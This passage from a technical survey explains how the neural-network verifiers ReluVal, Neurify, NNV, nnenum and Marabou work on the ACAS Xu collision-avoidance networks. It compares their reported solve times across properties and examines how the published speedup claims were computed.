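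ReluVal splits the input with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, it goes backwards through the network and bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input. An inactive ReLU has slope 0, an active one has slope 1, and an unstable one can have either, so ReluVal uses the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the steepest possible slope for each input by the width of that input's range, and halves the range of the input with the largest product. In the steering example, x has slope 1 and width 2, and y has slope 2 and width 4. The products are 2 and 8, so ReluVal would split y. The multiplication also makes inputs with different units comparable, such as a distance in feet and an angle in radians.

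The slopes sometimes make a split unnecessary. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, the output's highest and lowest values occur at the ends of that input's range, so ReluVal checks only those two end values. In the steering example the output rises with both inputs, so it is highest at x = 6 and y = 5, where it is 16. This monotonicity shortcut rarely applies to large boxes, because with many unstable neurons the possible slopes usually include both positive and negative values.

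ReluVal looks for counterexamples by running the network on the midpoint of each region whose bounds are inconclusive, and it stops if the output violates the property. By default it tries no other points, so it finds a counterexample only if splitting happens to produce a region whose midpoint violates the property.

Users can also let ReluVal continue after it finds a counterexample, to map where the property fails. One such test on N4,1 varied only the distance, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and checked whether the network advised a strong right turn. ReluVal cut the range into about 262,000 pieces, each about half an inch long. It proved the property up to 6,402 feet and found violations beyond that.

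Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which starts from an arbitrary input and follows the network's slopes towards a violation. They used 40 ACAS Xu instances on which ReluVal had already found violations. The attack succeeded on 24 of them with 50 starting points and on only 6 with 10.

Threads can check different regions at the same time, since no region depends on the result of another. The work is hard to divide evenly because some regions need many more splits than others, and ReluVal cannot identify them in advance. A few threads may therefore still be busy when the rest have finished. Starting a new thread for every region would take too long, so while it runs, ReluVal looks for the regions likely to need the most splits and redistributes them among the threads.

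### ReluVal's times

Wang and colleagues timed ReluVal and Reluplex on the ten properties from Katz and colleagues and on five new ones. ReluVal used several cores. Each time is the total in seconds for all the networks in that row, and ">" means that Reluplex reached a time limit.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | >30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1.1 |
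| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | >9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 158 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | >1,166 |
| 14 | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | >598 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 36 |

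Wang and colleagues summarize these results as an average speedup of 200 times, but none of the usual averages gives that figure. The mean of the 15 ratios is about 2,300, mainly because of property 12, and the median is 107. The total time fell by a factor of about 8.5. On the ten original properties, it fell from at least 13 days to about two, a factor of 6.4.

The ReluVal paper also highlights a property that ReluVal settled within 4 hours after Reluplex had timed out at more than 5 days. Only property 1 fits that description, at 4 hours and 3 minutes for ReluVal and 5.1 days for Reluplex. Both figures are totals for 45 networks, not times for a single proof, and Katz and colleagues had completed 41 of the 45 proofs with Reluplex.

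Property 1 is still a success for ReluVal, although the property's wide margin favours verifiers that compute bounds. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes a method that computes the exact set of possible outputs before checking the property. The method was not faster than ReluVal on property 1, because the large input box contains so many linear pieces.

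The margin probably also explains why ReluVal needed only 47 seconds for property 6 but more than four hours for property 9, even though property 6's input region has 1,760 times the volume. Both properties require one advisory to have the lowest score. The required advisory's score is probably far below the others in most of property 6's region but close to another score somewhere in property 9's.

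Properties 5 and 11 show how a property's wording affects the solve time, since they use the same network and input box. ReluVal took 217 seconds to prove property 5, which requires strong right to have the lowest score. It took 28 seconds to prove property 11, which only requires strong right to score lower than clear of conflict.

On property 2, ReluVal was hardly faster than Reluplex. This property took two-thirds of ReluVal's total time on the ten original properties, almost an hour per network. Most of these instances are SAT, so ReluVal has to keep splitting until the midpoint of a region violates the property. It may split many regions that contain no counterexample before it reaches one that does.

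Wang and colleagues left N4,2 and N5,3 out of the comparison on property 2. They say that the property holds on both networks and that Reluplex's counterexamples came from rounding errors. Bak and colleagues later agreed about N4,2 but reported a counterexample on N5,3.

### What each technique contributed

Wang and colleagues measured how much each technique saved compared with plain interval arithmetic with splitting. Depth is the number of splits between the original box and a region that needs no further splitting.

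| Technique | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Splitting the most influential input | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity shortcut | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Saving 99.99% of the time makes a program 10,000 times as fast, and saving 96.04% makes it about 25 times as fast. The monotonicity shortcut speeds it up by a factor of only 1.2.

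Small reductions in depth save a lot of time because each extra level can double the number of regions. Wang and colleagues later plotted Neurify's solve times for 37 ACAS Xu proofs against depth and found that the times grew exponentially.

The 10,000-fold gain cannot apply to every property, because ReluVal without symbolic intervals would then have needed more than four years for property 1. The measurements presumably come from easier instances. Still, symbolic intervals clearly helped by far the most, and choosing the right input to split helped much more than the monotonicity shortcut.

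### Neurify's sloping lines

Neurify addresses ReluVal's main weakness, the loss of the expression at an unstable neuron. It encloses the ReLU between two parallel sloping lines, so both bounds still depend on the inputs. If the neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are

- upper: y = u(x − l)/(u − l)
- lower: y = ux/(u − l)

Neurify keeps the usual upper line. The usual relaxation has two lower lines, but a symbolic interval can hold only one lower expression, so Neurify uses a single line through the origin. If its slope is k, the line is too low by u(1 − k) at the right end and by −kl at the left end. These errors are equal when k = u/(u − l), which is the slope of the upper line. Wang and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines has a smaller maximum error. That maximum is −ul/(u − l) for both lines, whereas ReluVal's error can be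 as large as u.

For an input between −1 and 3, the lines are 3(x + 1)/4 and 3x/4, and the error is at most 0.75, compared with 3 for ReluVal. The effect on the output of the one-neuron network is large:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 1.5 |
| ReluVal | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Neurify | −0.25 | 1.5 |

Neurify's upper bound is exact because the −x/2 in the output partly cancels the slope of the line. Its lower bound is too low to prove that the output stays above −0.1, but splitting the input range once, at x = 1, is enough to prove it. The neuron is stable on the right half. On the left half, the lower line is x/2, which cancels −x/2 completely, so the lower bound there is 0. ReluVal's lower bound on the left half is still −0.5, so ReluVal needs a second split.

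In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper expressions already differ before the ReLU is applied, and Neurify relaxes each one using its own range. Suppose the lower expression ranges from −4 to 1 and the upper one from −1 to 3. Using the combined range from −4 to 3 for both would give errors of up to 1.71. With separate ranges, the errors are at most 0.8 for the lower expression and 0.75 for the upper one.

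Wang and colleagues report that this relaxation cuts the error by 59.64% more on average than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. In their test on three networks that recognize handwritten digits, it made the output ranges 51 to 56% narrower than plain interval arithmetic did. They did not publish a similar breakdown for ACAS Xu.

### Splitting neurons with a linear solver

Neurify also has a second way to split, which Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement. Instead of dividing an input range, it splits on an unstable neuron:

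1. Compute bounds for the whole network and list the unstable neurons.
2. Bound the slope of the output with respect to each of these neurons' inputs, and choose the neuron with the steepest slope.
3. Split the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is above zero.
4. Give each case to lp_solve, a linear-programming solver. It looks for a point in the input box that satisfies the case's condition and violates the property according to the relaxed output bounds.
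5. If neither case has such a point, the property holds. If the solver finds one, run the real network on it. A genuine violation ends the search with SAT, and otherwise Neurify splits on another neuron.

The solver does not compute the bounds themselves, but Neurify needs it because a condition such as "this neuron's input is at most zero" cuts the input box at an angle, leaving a region that is not a box. Neurify therefore cannot find the extreme values just by setting each input to one end of its range. Like other forms of ReLU splitting, the method is complete.

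Wang and colleagues developed this method for networks with many inputs, where input splitting works poorly. They tested 100 images of handwritten digits on a network with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 5. Neurify timed out on 58 images with the sloping lines alone and on 12 with neuron splitting.

Neurify doesn't appear to split neurons on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes Neurify as proving ACAS Xu properties by splitting the input region and searching for counterexamples at random points. It uses the solver only on other networks. The sloping lines are therefore the most likely reason Neurify is faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu.

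### Neurify's times

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on the same 15 properties and repeated the earlier figures for ReluVal and Reluplex. The times are again totals in seconds.

| Property | ReluVal | Neurify | Speedup over ReluVal | Speedup over Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,603 | 459 | 32 | >967 |
| 2 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 19,019 | 601 | 32 | 58 |
| 4 | 442 | 55 | 8 | 255 |
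| 5 | 217 | 21 | 10 | 1,086 |
| 6 | 47 | 1.5 | 31 | 148,872 |
| 7 | 9,240 | 564 | 16 | >153 |
| 8 | 40 | 33 | 1.2 | 1,302 |
| 9 | 15,640 | 921 | 17 | 126 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 9 | 20,416 |
| 11 | 28 | 0.6 | 45 | 7,089 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 19,664 |
| 13 | 148 | 38 | 4 | >4,534 |
| 14 | 289 | 23 | 13 | >7,556 |
| 15 | 877 | 92 | 10 | 342 |

Neurify was faster than ReluVal on every property except property 12, which both finished almost instantly. Wang and colleagues claim that Neurify is 20 times faster on average. The ratios in the table average about 16, and the total time fell by a factor of 9. The factor for the total is lower mostly because of property 2, which takes up 85% of Neurify's total time. Without property 2, the total fell by a factor of 22.

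Wang and colleagues are less consistent about the speedup over Reluplex, giving 5,000 times as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. Five properties in the table have speedups above 5,000, including almost 149,000 for property 6, and the median is 1,086. The total time for the ten original properties fell by a factor of at least 59.

Wang and colleagues report that Neurify settled all 178 of their ACAS Xu instances within an hour each, 141 as UNSAT and 37 as SAT. In outside tests reported in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), Neurify proved property 1 on all 45 networks.

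Wu and colleagues ran Neurify on the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, also with an hour for each. It solved 133 of the 135 UNSAT instances in a total of 1,438 seconds, or about 11 seconds each. It solved only 39 of the 45 SAT instances, averaging 107 seconds each. The eight failures may all be among the 15 network–property pairs that Wang and colleagues did not test, but the difference in speed suggests a more general weakness on SAT instances. Wu and colleagues say that Neurify's results on these instances depend on lucky guesses.

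They also observed that Neurify solved very few instances after the first 1,500 seconds. They suggested this may be because it splits the input region so readily that the number of regions grows exponentially.

### The dependencies that remained

Neurify's expressions keep track of the inputs but not of unstable neurons, so the dependency problem still occurs with those neurons. Suppose h = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, and two neurons in the next layer compute h + 2 and h + 1. Their difference is always 1. Neurify's upper bound for the difference uses the upper line (x + 1)/2 for h in the first neuron and the lower line x/2 in the second. This gives 1.5, because the bound uses two different values of h for the same x.

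In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) reduced this error with a verifier called DPNeurifyFV, which treats some unstable neurons as additional variables. In the example, h then cancels and the difference is exactly 1. The idea comes from NeuroDiff, an earlier tool for comparing two networks. However, each new variable hides the neuron's dependence on the inputs, which can prevent other terms from cancelling later. Kern and colleagues therefore allowed at most 20 new variables and limited how many could come from one layer.

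DPNeurifyFV also chooses which input to split by estimating how much halving each input's range would tighten the bounds of all the unstable neurons. ReluVal's rule uses only the effect on the output, which Kern and colleagues regard as a poor guide to where the error comes from. When looking for counterexamples, DPNeurifyFV tries the point where the symbolic bound predicts the worst violation instead of the midpoint. Calculating the bound already produces this point, so finding it takes no extra work.

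With one thread and a limit of 60 seconds per instance, DPNeurifyFV solved 178 of the 180 instances in a total of 52.7 seconds. Kern and colleagues also tested versions that each lacked one of the changes. Times are in seconds and cover only the solved instances.

| Version | SAT solved | Time | UNSAT solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45 | 12.8 | 133 | 39.9 |
| Midpoints for counterexamples | 45 | 25.8 | 133 | 40.5 |
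| Without the new splitting rule | 45 | 100.2 | 132 | 245.6 |
| Without additional variables | 45 | 137.3 | 124 | 1,253.5 |

The additional variables made the largest difference, both to the number of proofs and to the time. Removing them increased the time for SAT instances more than tenfold, while going back to midpoints as test points doubled it. Tighter bounds let a verifier discard regions without counterexamples sooner, so it reaches those that contain them earlier. ReluVal's long searches on property 2 may therefore have been due as much to its loose bounds as to its use of midpoints.

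## How did star-set methods go from slow exact analysis to seconds?

ReluVal and Neurify lose some accuracy at unstable neurons and recover it by splitting the input box. Early star-set methods instead computed exactly which outputs a network can produce, by cutting the input region wherever a neuron changes sign. This avoids approximation error but can leave an enormous number of pieces to process.

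*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) implemented the method in a verifier called NNV, which took three and a half hours on property 9. A later program, nnenum, examines exactly the same pieces and took 88 seconds. According to its developer, the version of nnenum in the 2020 competition settled every ACAS Xu instance in less than 10 seconds.

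### Running a network on a set

A star set describes a polytope, which is a region with flat sides. It has a centre c, a list of basis vectors v1 to vm, and linear constraints on m coefficients. It contains every point

x = c + α1v1 + … + αmvm

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints, or in symbols Cα ≤ d. At the start of an ACAS Xu problem, the five coefficients are simply the five inputs. The centre is zero, each basis vector stands for one input, and the constraints are the ten bounds of the input box.

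A linear layer multiplies every point by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants b. For a star set, this means replacing c by Wc + b and each basis vector v by Wv. The constraints stay the same, and the result is exact. After the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, the set lies in a space of 50 dimensions, one per neuron, but it still has only five coefficients. This step is much harder for a program that stores a polytope as a list of its faces, because it has to convert back and forth between faces and corners. An earlier method of this kind by Tran and colleagues timed out on 7 of the 17 instances in their 2019 test.

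Here is a small example. Two inputs, α1 and α2, each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer with two neurons computes

- x1 = α1 + α2 + 1
- x2 = α1 − α2 + 3

The set after this layer has the centre (1, 3) and the basis vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron's value is a linear expression in the coefficients, so two linear programs give its range, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. The second neuron ranges from 1 to 5, so it is active everywhere and its ReLU changes nothing. The first ranges from −1 to 3, so it is unstable, and the program cuts the set in two where x1 is zero:

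| Part | Centre | Basis vectors | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron active | (1, 3) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | α1 + α2 ≥ −1 |
| First neuron inactive | (0, 3) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | α1 + α2 ≤ −1 |

In the inactive part, the ReLU sets the first neuron to zero, so the program sets the first entry of the centre and of each basis vector to zero. Both parts are still star sets, so the program can pass them to the next layer.

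Suppose the network's output is the second neuron minus the first. In the active part the output is 2 − 2α2, which ranges from 0 to 4, and in the inactive part it is α1 − α2 + 3, which ranges from 2 to 4. The network's exact output range is therefore 0 to 4, while plain interval arithmetic gives a wider range of −2 to 5.

To check a property, the program adds the conditions for a violation to the constraints of each final set and uses a linear solver to look for coefficients that satisfy them all. Any coefficients it finds are the inputs of a counterexample. If no set has such coefficients, the property holds.

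The exact method can also describe all the counterexamples. Tran and colleagues tested an invented property on N2,8 and found that 60 of the 421 final sets violated it. The parts of the input box that lead to those 60 sets contain every counterexample and nothing else, and NNV assembled them in about one second. The method can also reuse the final sets to check other properties on the same input box.

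### How many sets are there?

Every cut turns one set into two, so N unstable neurons can produce up to 2^N sets. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the number of sets for properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks. Property 3 produced from 88 sets on N5,7 to 70,631 on N1,1, and property 4 produced from 157 to 19,143.

The counts stay low because a neuron cuts a set only if the neuron's boundary passes through that set. A boundary is flat within each set, and a set that has already been cut several times covers only a small part of the five-dimensional box, so most boundaries miss it. Neurons deep in the network may be unstable over the whole box but stable on nearly every set.

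This argument depends on the small number of inputs and on the size of the box. On N3,3, property 3 gives 7,848 sets, and property 9, which has a different input box, gives 338,600. For property 7, whose box is the entire input space, Bak and colleagues went through hundreds of millions of sets before finding a counterexample. Tran and colleagues tried the exact method on handwritten-digit recognition networks with 784 inputs. It ran out of time after an hour on one with 250 neurons, fewer than an ACAS Xu network has.

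Solve time depends mostly on the number of sets. For property 3 in the 2020 test, which used four cores, NNV spent about 5 or 6 milliseconds per set on each of the four networks with more than 20,000 sets. N1,1 took 399 seconds and N5,7 took less than 2 seconds.

### NNV's exact and over-approximate modes

NNV can also avoid the cuts. In its over-approximate mode, it gives each unstable neuron a new coefficient h for the output of its ReLU and adds the three lines of the usual relaxation as constraints on h. Each layer then has only one set, however many neurons are unstable. In the example, the upper line for the first neuron is 3(x1 + 1)/4. The lowest output over the enlarged set is −0.5, at α1 = −1 and α2 = 1, where the constraints allow h to be 1.5 although the ReLU gives 1. The over-approximate mode can therefore prove that the output stays above −1 but not that it stays above −0.25,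 while the exact mode proves both.

Because h is a separate coefficient, it cancels when two neurons in the next layer both use it. Neurify lacks this cancellation, and DPNeurifyFV later added it for up to 20 neurons. NNV does it for all neurons, which makes its linear programs larger. An ACAS Xu set can grow to 305 coefficients and 910 constraints, and finding each neuron's range takes longer with every layer.

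Two cheaper relaxations that Tran and colleagues built into NNV for comparison are less accurate. One uses zonotopes, which are affine images of a box, and encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram. The other, the abstract domain of a verifier called DeepPoly, keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower lines. These are the results for properties 3 and 4 in the 2020 test, with times in seconds for all 45 networks:

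| Method | Property 3: settled | Time | Property 4: settled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 | 45 | 11,880 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 | 45 | 27 |
| NNV, exact | 45 | 1,371 | 45 | 470 |
| NNV, over-approximate | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| DeepPoly's domain | 19 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

NNV's exact mode was 21 to 25 times as fast as Reluplex on these properties, but ReluVal was faster still. NNV's over-approximate mode was the fastest of the methods that proved more than half of the 90 instances, but it left 29 undecided.

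Six of those 29 instances are SAT, and this mode cannot settle SAT instances. An overlap between its enlarged set and the region of violations doesn't prove a violation, because the overlap may consist entirely of points that the network never produces. NNV can then only test sample inputs in search of a real counterexample. The other 23 are true properties for which the relaxation was too loose, and NNV can improve the result only by starting again in exact mode.

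### The claim of 118 times

The 2019 paper reports that the over-approximate mode is on average 118 times faster than Reluplex. This figure is the mean of the per-instance speedups on 17 test instances, including three instances of property 2 for which the mode returned "unknown". On the 14 instances it proved, the mean speedup is about 105 and the median about 84. The speedups range from 8 to 434.

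An average speedup that includes undecided instances can be misleading. In the same table, zonotopes average a speedup of 12,734 times over Reluplex, although they proved only 5 of the 17 instances.

For the exact mode, Tran and colleagues report an average speedup of 19 times over Reluplex, but NNV ran on 90 cores and Reluplex on one. On property 3 of N2,8, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while NNV took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on 10 cores and 31 on 90. The speedup on this instance therefore came entirely from the extra cores. The over-approximate mode used a single core, so it was faster than Reluplex because it did less computation.

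The instances in this test may also differ from the standard ones. Tran and colleagues report that property 2 holds on all five networks they tested, but Bak and colleagues found counterexamples on all five. Reluplex's time on N2,8 also fell from 653 seconds to 83 seconds in the 2020 test. Different input boxes would explain both discrepancies.

### How nnenum made each set cheaper

nnenum is a Python program that enumerates the same sets as NNV's exact mode. Bak and colleagues added one optimization after another and timed each version on the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. None of the changes reduces the number of sets, so any gain on a true property has to come from spending less time on each one.

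The table shows how many instances were solved in their list of individual times, and the times in seconds for two UNSAT instances on N1,1. Unless otherwise noted in the text, each version includes the changes listed above it.

| Version | Solved | Property 3 | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 561 | – |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 526 | – |
| Neuron ranges instead of copies | 131 | 232 | 404 |
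| Sample point | 147 | 116 | 159 |
| Zonotope | 147 | 80 | 165 |
| Early ranges | 152 | 58 | 128 |
| Contraction with linear programs | 157 | 103 | 67 |
| Simple contraction | 166 | 58 | 46 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 12 | 10 |

Depth-first search follows one set through to the output before going back for the others, whereas NNV takes all the sets through one layer before starting the next and so reaches the outputs only at the end. The change makes little difference on UNSAT instances, where the program has to process every set, and all 34 additional instances it solved are SAT. For property 2 on network N2,2, the time fell from more than 600 seconds to 0.7 seconds. Depth-first search also needs less memory because fewer unfinished sets are waiting at any time.

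Before each ReLU, the program must check whether the neuron can be positive, negative or both on the current set. The first version made two copies of the set, constrained the neuron to be at most zero in one and at least zero in the other, and used a linear solver to test whether each copy contained any points. Computing the neuron's minimum and maximum instead gives more information than necessary, but it avoids the copies and more than halved the time for property 3.

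After that, the program spent most of its time solving linear programs, as Bak (2020) explains in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. Most of the remaining changes reduce the number it has to solve.

nnenum keeps one sample point from each set and runs it through the network along with the set. If a neuron is positive at that point, nnenum only has to compute the neuron's minimum over the set. The neuron is unstable if the minimum is negative and active otherwise, so one linear program is enough instead of two. Tracking the sample point halved the time for property 3 and raised the number of solved instances from 131 to 147.

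nnenum encloses each star set in a zonotope, which has the same centre and basis vectors but limits the coefficients only by a box. The range of a neuron is then simple to compute as a sum, because each coefficient can be set to whichever end of its range gives the larger or smaller value. If the neuron's range has only one sign, nnenum solves no linear program for it. Otherwise, it uses the exact star set. The zonotope cut the time for property 3 by almost a third but did not help on property 2, whose input box is much larger. Without the sample point, the zonotope version solved only 131 instances.

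A cut at an angle does not leave a box, so nnenum at first did not apply the cuts to the zonotope. As a set shrank, its zonotope stayed the same size and became less useful.

**Early ranges.** A neuron that is stable on a set is also stable on every part of that set. nnenum therefore checks all 50 neurons of a layer before it makes the first cut. One early check can replace many later ones, because each cut doubles the number of sets on which nnenum would have to repeat the check. nnenum still has to check unstable neurons again after each cut, but checking early saved about a quarter of the time overall on both instances.

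**Contraction.** After a cut, nnenum shrinks the zonotope's box to the smallest one that still encloses the whole set. In the earlier example, the inactive part has the constraint α1 + α2 ≤ −1. Since α2 is at least −1, α1 can be at most 0, and likewise α2 can be at most 0. The range of each variable shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0], so the box has a quarter of its original area. A neuron in the next layer that computes x2 − 1.5 then has a range of 0.5 to 2.5 instead of −0.5 to 3.5, so it no longer needs a linear program.

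Bak and colleagues tried two ways to compute the smaller box. The exact method solves ten linear programs, two for each input, to find the smallest possible box. The simple method looks only at the newest constraint and needs no linear program, but it can miss reductions that follow from several constraints together. The exact method nearly halved the time for property 2 but made property 3 slower, because it took more time than it saved. The simple method was at least as fast on both and solved nine more instances overall.

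The final version runs on 12 threads. Each has its own list of unfinished sets and passes some to another thread when that thread runs out. On a laptop with six physical cores, this cut the times for the two instances by a factor of about five. It also brought the last 14 instances, all of property 1, within the time limit.

Before multithreading, the optimizations made nnenum about ten times as fast on property 3 of network N1,1. With all the changes, it solved each of the 180 instances in less than ten minutes on the laptop, and Bak and colleagues describe it as the first verifier to do so.

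### The comparison with other verifiers

Bak and colleagues ran three other verifiers, including Reluplex's successor Marabou, on the same laptop with the same limit. The table shows how many instances each program solved, again counted from the individual times.

| Verifier | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
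| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV, exact | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

For the properties that apply to single networks, they also included ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that combines zonotopes with a mixed-integer solver. Times are in seconds, and a dash means no result.

| Property | Network | Answer | nnenum | ERAN | Neurify | NNV, exact | Marabou |
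|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N1,1 | UNSAT | 13 | – | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | N1,1 | UNSAT | 67 | – | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | N1,1 | UNSAT | 76 | – | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | N1,9 | SAT | 5,948 | – | 804 | – | – |
| 8 | N2,9 | SAT | 0.7 | – | 64 | – | – |
| 9 | N3,3 | UNSAT | 88 | 318 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | N4,5 | UNSAT | 12 | – | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

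ERAN appears only under property 9 because it supported no other ACAS Xu property at the time. Its setup for that property first divides the input box into 6,300 parts. The 318 seconds do not include the time spent finding the number of parts to use.

Bak and colleagues claim that nnenum is more than 100 times as fast as NNV's original enumeration. On property 9, where both programs went through 338,600 sets, nnenum was 143 times as fast, taking about a quarter of a millisecond per set to NNV's 37 milliseconds. Of the 180 instances, NNV could finish only ones on properties 3 and 4, and there nnenum was never more than about 47 times as fast. The speedup is much larger on many SAT instances, where a counterexample exists. On 35 of the 45 networks, nnenum found a counterexample to property 2 in about five seconds or less, while NNV had found none after 600 seconds. Much of that difference comes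 from nnenum's depth-first search.

Whether nnenum is faster than Neurify depends on the margin. On property 1, which has a wide margin, Neurify needed at most 47 seconds per network, and on N4,6 it took 22 seconds while nnenum took 408. Where the margin is narrow, Neurify has to split many times, and enumeration can be faster. On property 3 with N3,6, Neurify took 151 seconds and nnenum took about one. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster on the instances that took more than about two seconds.

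On property 9, Neurify was 32 times as fast as NNV, but nnenum was more than four times as fast as Neurify. NNV and nnenum enumerate the same sets exactly, so whether exact enumeration is faster than Neurify on this property depends on the implementation.

### Over-approximate first, split later

NNV's over-approximate mode did not look like a promising addition, because Bak and colleagues found that it could prove only 68 of the 180 instances and that exact enumeration was already fast on all of them. The over-approximate mode saved the most time on property 3 and N3,3, where it took 1.2 seconds instead of 3.1.

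However, they had applied the relaxation only once, to the whole input box. The later nnenum applies it again after each cut:

1. Take a set through the rest of the network, relaxing the unstable neurons instead of cutting at them.
2. If the resulting outputs include no violation, drop the set.
3. If they do, cut the set at one unstable neuron and repeat the procedure on both parts.

This is branch and bound with ReLU splitting. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation gives a lowest output of −0.5, so nnenum can prove that the output stays above −1 without splitting. To prove that it stays above −0.25, nnenum splits once, at the first neuron. Neither part has unstable neurons, and their lowest outputs are 0 and 2. The number of sets now depends on the margin by which the property holds, which removes the main disadvantage of enumeration on property 1.

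Bak's documentation for *nnenum* lists three types of zonotopes and the star-set relaxation as the levels of accuracy the program combines. Zonotopes are faster because they need no linear programs, but star sets are tighter. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes how a zonotope can represent a relaxed neuron with one additional dimension, which covers the width of the parallelogram around the ReLU. The paper uses the same combination of relaxing and cutting for a different task, checking whether two networks give nearly the same outputs.

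Combining the two steps in the obvious way makes nnenum slower, which the paper *nnenum* (2021) attributes to a cascade of errors. In the example, a neuron in the next layer that computes x2 − h + 0.25 is always at least 0.25, so it is stable. With the relaxation, its range starts at −0.25, so it looks unstable and the program has to relax it too, which widens the ranges in the layer after it. By the last layer the outputs may be far too wide to prove anything, in which case the program has spent time on a failed attempt before making the cut it needed anyway. The paper therefore treats the optimizations, and measurements of their effects, as essential to the method.

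For SAT instances, nnenum can also run standard attacks alongside the enumeration to search directly for a violating input. If an attack finds one, nnenum doesn't need to analyze the remaining sets.

### The 2020 competition

The first VNN-COMP took place in the summer of 2020. According to Bak's slides, the ACAS Xu category had 186 instances, and six tools had results. Bak reports that nnenum was the only one to settle every instance, each in less than 10 seconds. The 2021 paper adds that nnenum was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than the other tools.

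A few months earlier, exact enumeration had taken up to 408 seconds for an instance of properties 1 to 4. It had taken 5,948 seconds for property 7, which was also among the 186 instances if they were the same as in later competitions.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the hardware. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* that in 2020 each team ran its own tool on its own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. Brix and colleagues therefore consider the results incomparable, and the organizers did not name a winner.

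Property 2 on N4,2, one of the hardest proofs in the set, allows a rough check. The exact version took about 15 seconds to process its 484,555 sets on a server with 48 physical cores. The *vnncomp2021 results* list 6.4 seconds for nnenum on the same instance, on a server with 48 virtual cores, so the later version was more than twice as fast without more cores.

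## What did Marabou gain by rebuilding the simplex approach?

The Reluplex team kept using simplex after symbolic intervals and star sets overtook it. In 2019 they released Marabou, a new program with the same basic search, its own simplex engine, better bounds and a mode that uses several cores. Without that mode, it was only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as Reluplex on properties 3 and 4. Later versions no longer use Reluplex's repairs by default, and they compute bounds for the whole network at every step of the search.

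### The first version

At first, Marabou searched much as Reluplex did, repairing ReLUs and splitting those that needed too many repairs. Its developers changed the parts of the solver around this loop.

Reluplex used GLPK, an open-source solver, for its linear equations, and passing problems and results between the two slowed it down. GLPK also tends to set variables to one end of their range. This works for linear problems, but satisfying a ReLU constraint may require a value in between. Marabou's own engine avoids the overhead of passing data to a separate solver and can choose other values, although its developers said in 2019 that they had made little use of this freedom.

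Marabou also reasons about the whole network. Reluplex tightened bounds one equation at a time, while Marabou also stores the order of the layers and uses ReluVal's symbolic intervals to compute bounds from the current input ranges. If a neuron is stable within these bounds, Marabou doesn't have to repair or split it.

The third addition was a divide-and-conquer mode, which puts input splitting around the ReLU search:

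1. Try to solve the problem within T seconds.
2. If time runs out, divide the input box into k parts and add them to a queue, each with a time budget m times as long.
3. Take the next part from the queue and repeat. Stop with SAT if any part contains a counterexample, and with UNSAT when the queue is empty.

The developers used T = 5, k = 4 and m = 1.5. Marabou therefore spends up to 5 seconds on the whole box, up to 7.5 seconds on each of four parts, and up to 11.25 seconds on each of the smaller parts into which those are split. Several cores can work on different parts at once. The mode can also save time on a single core, because smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

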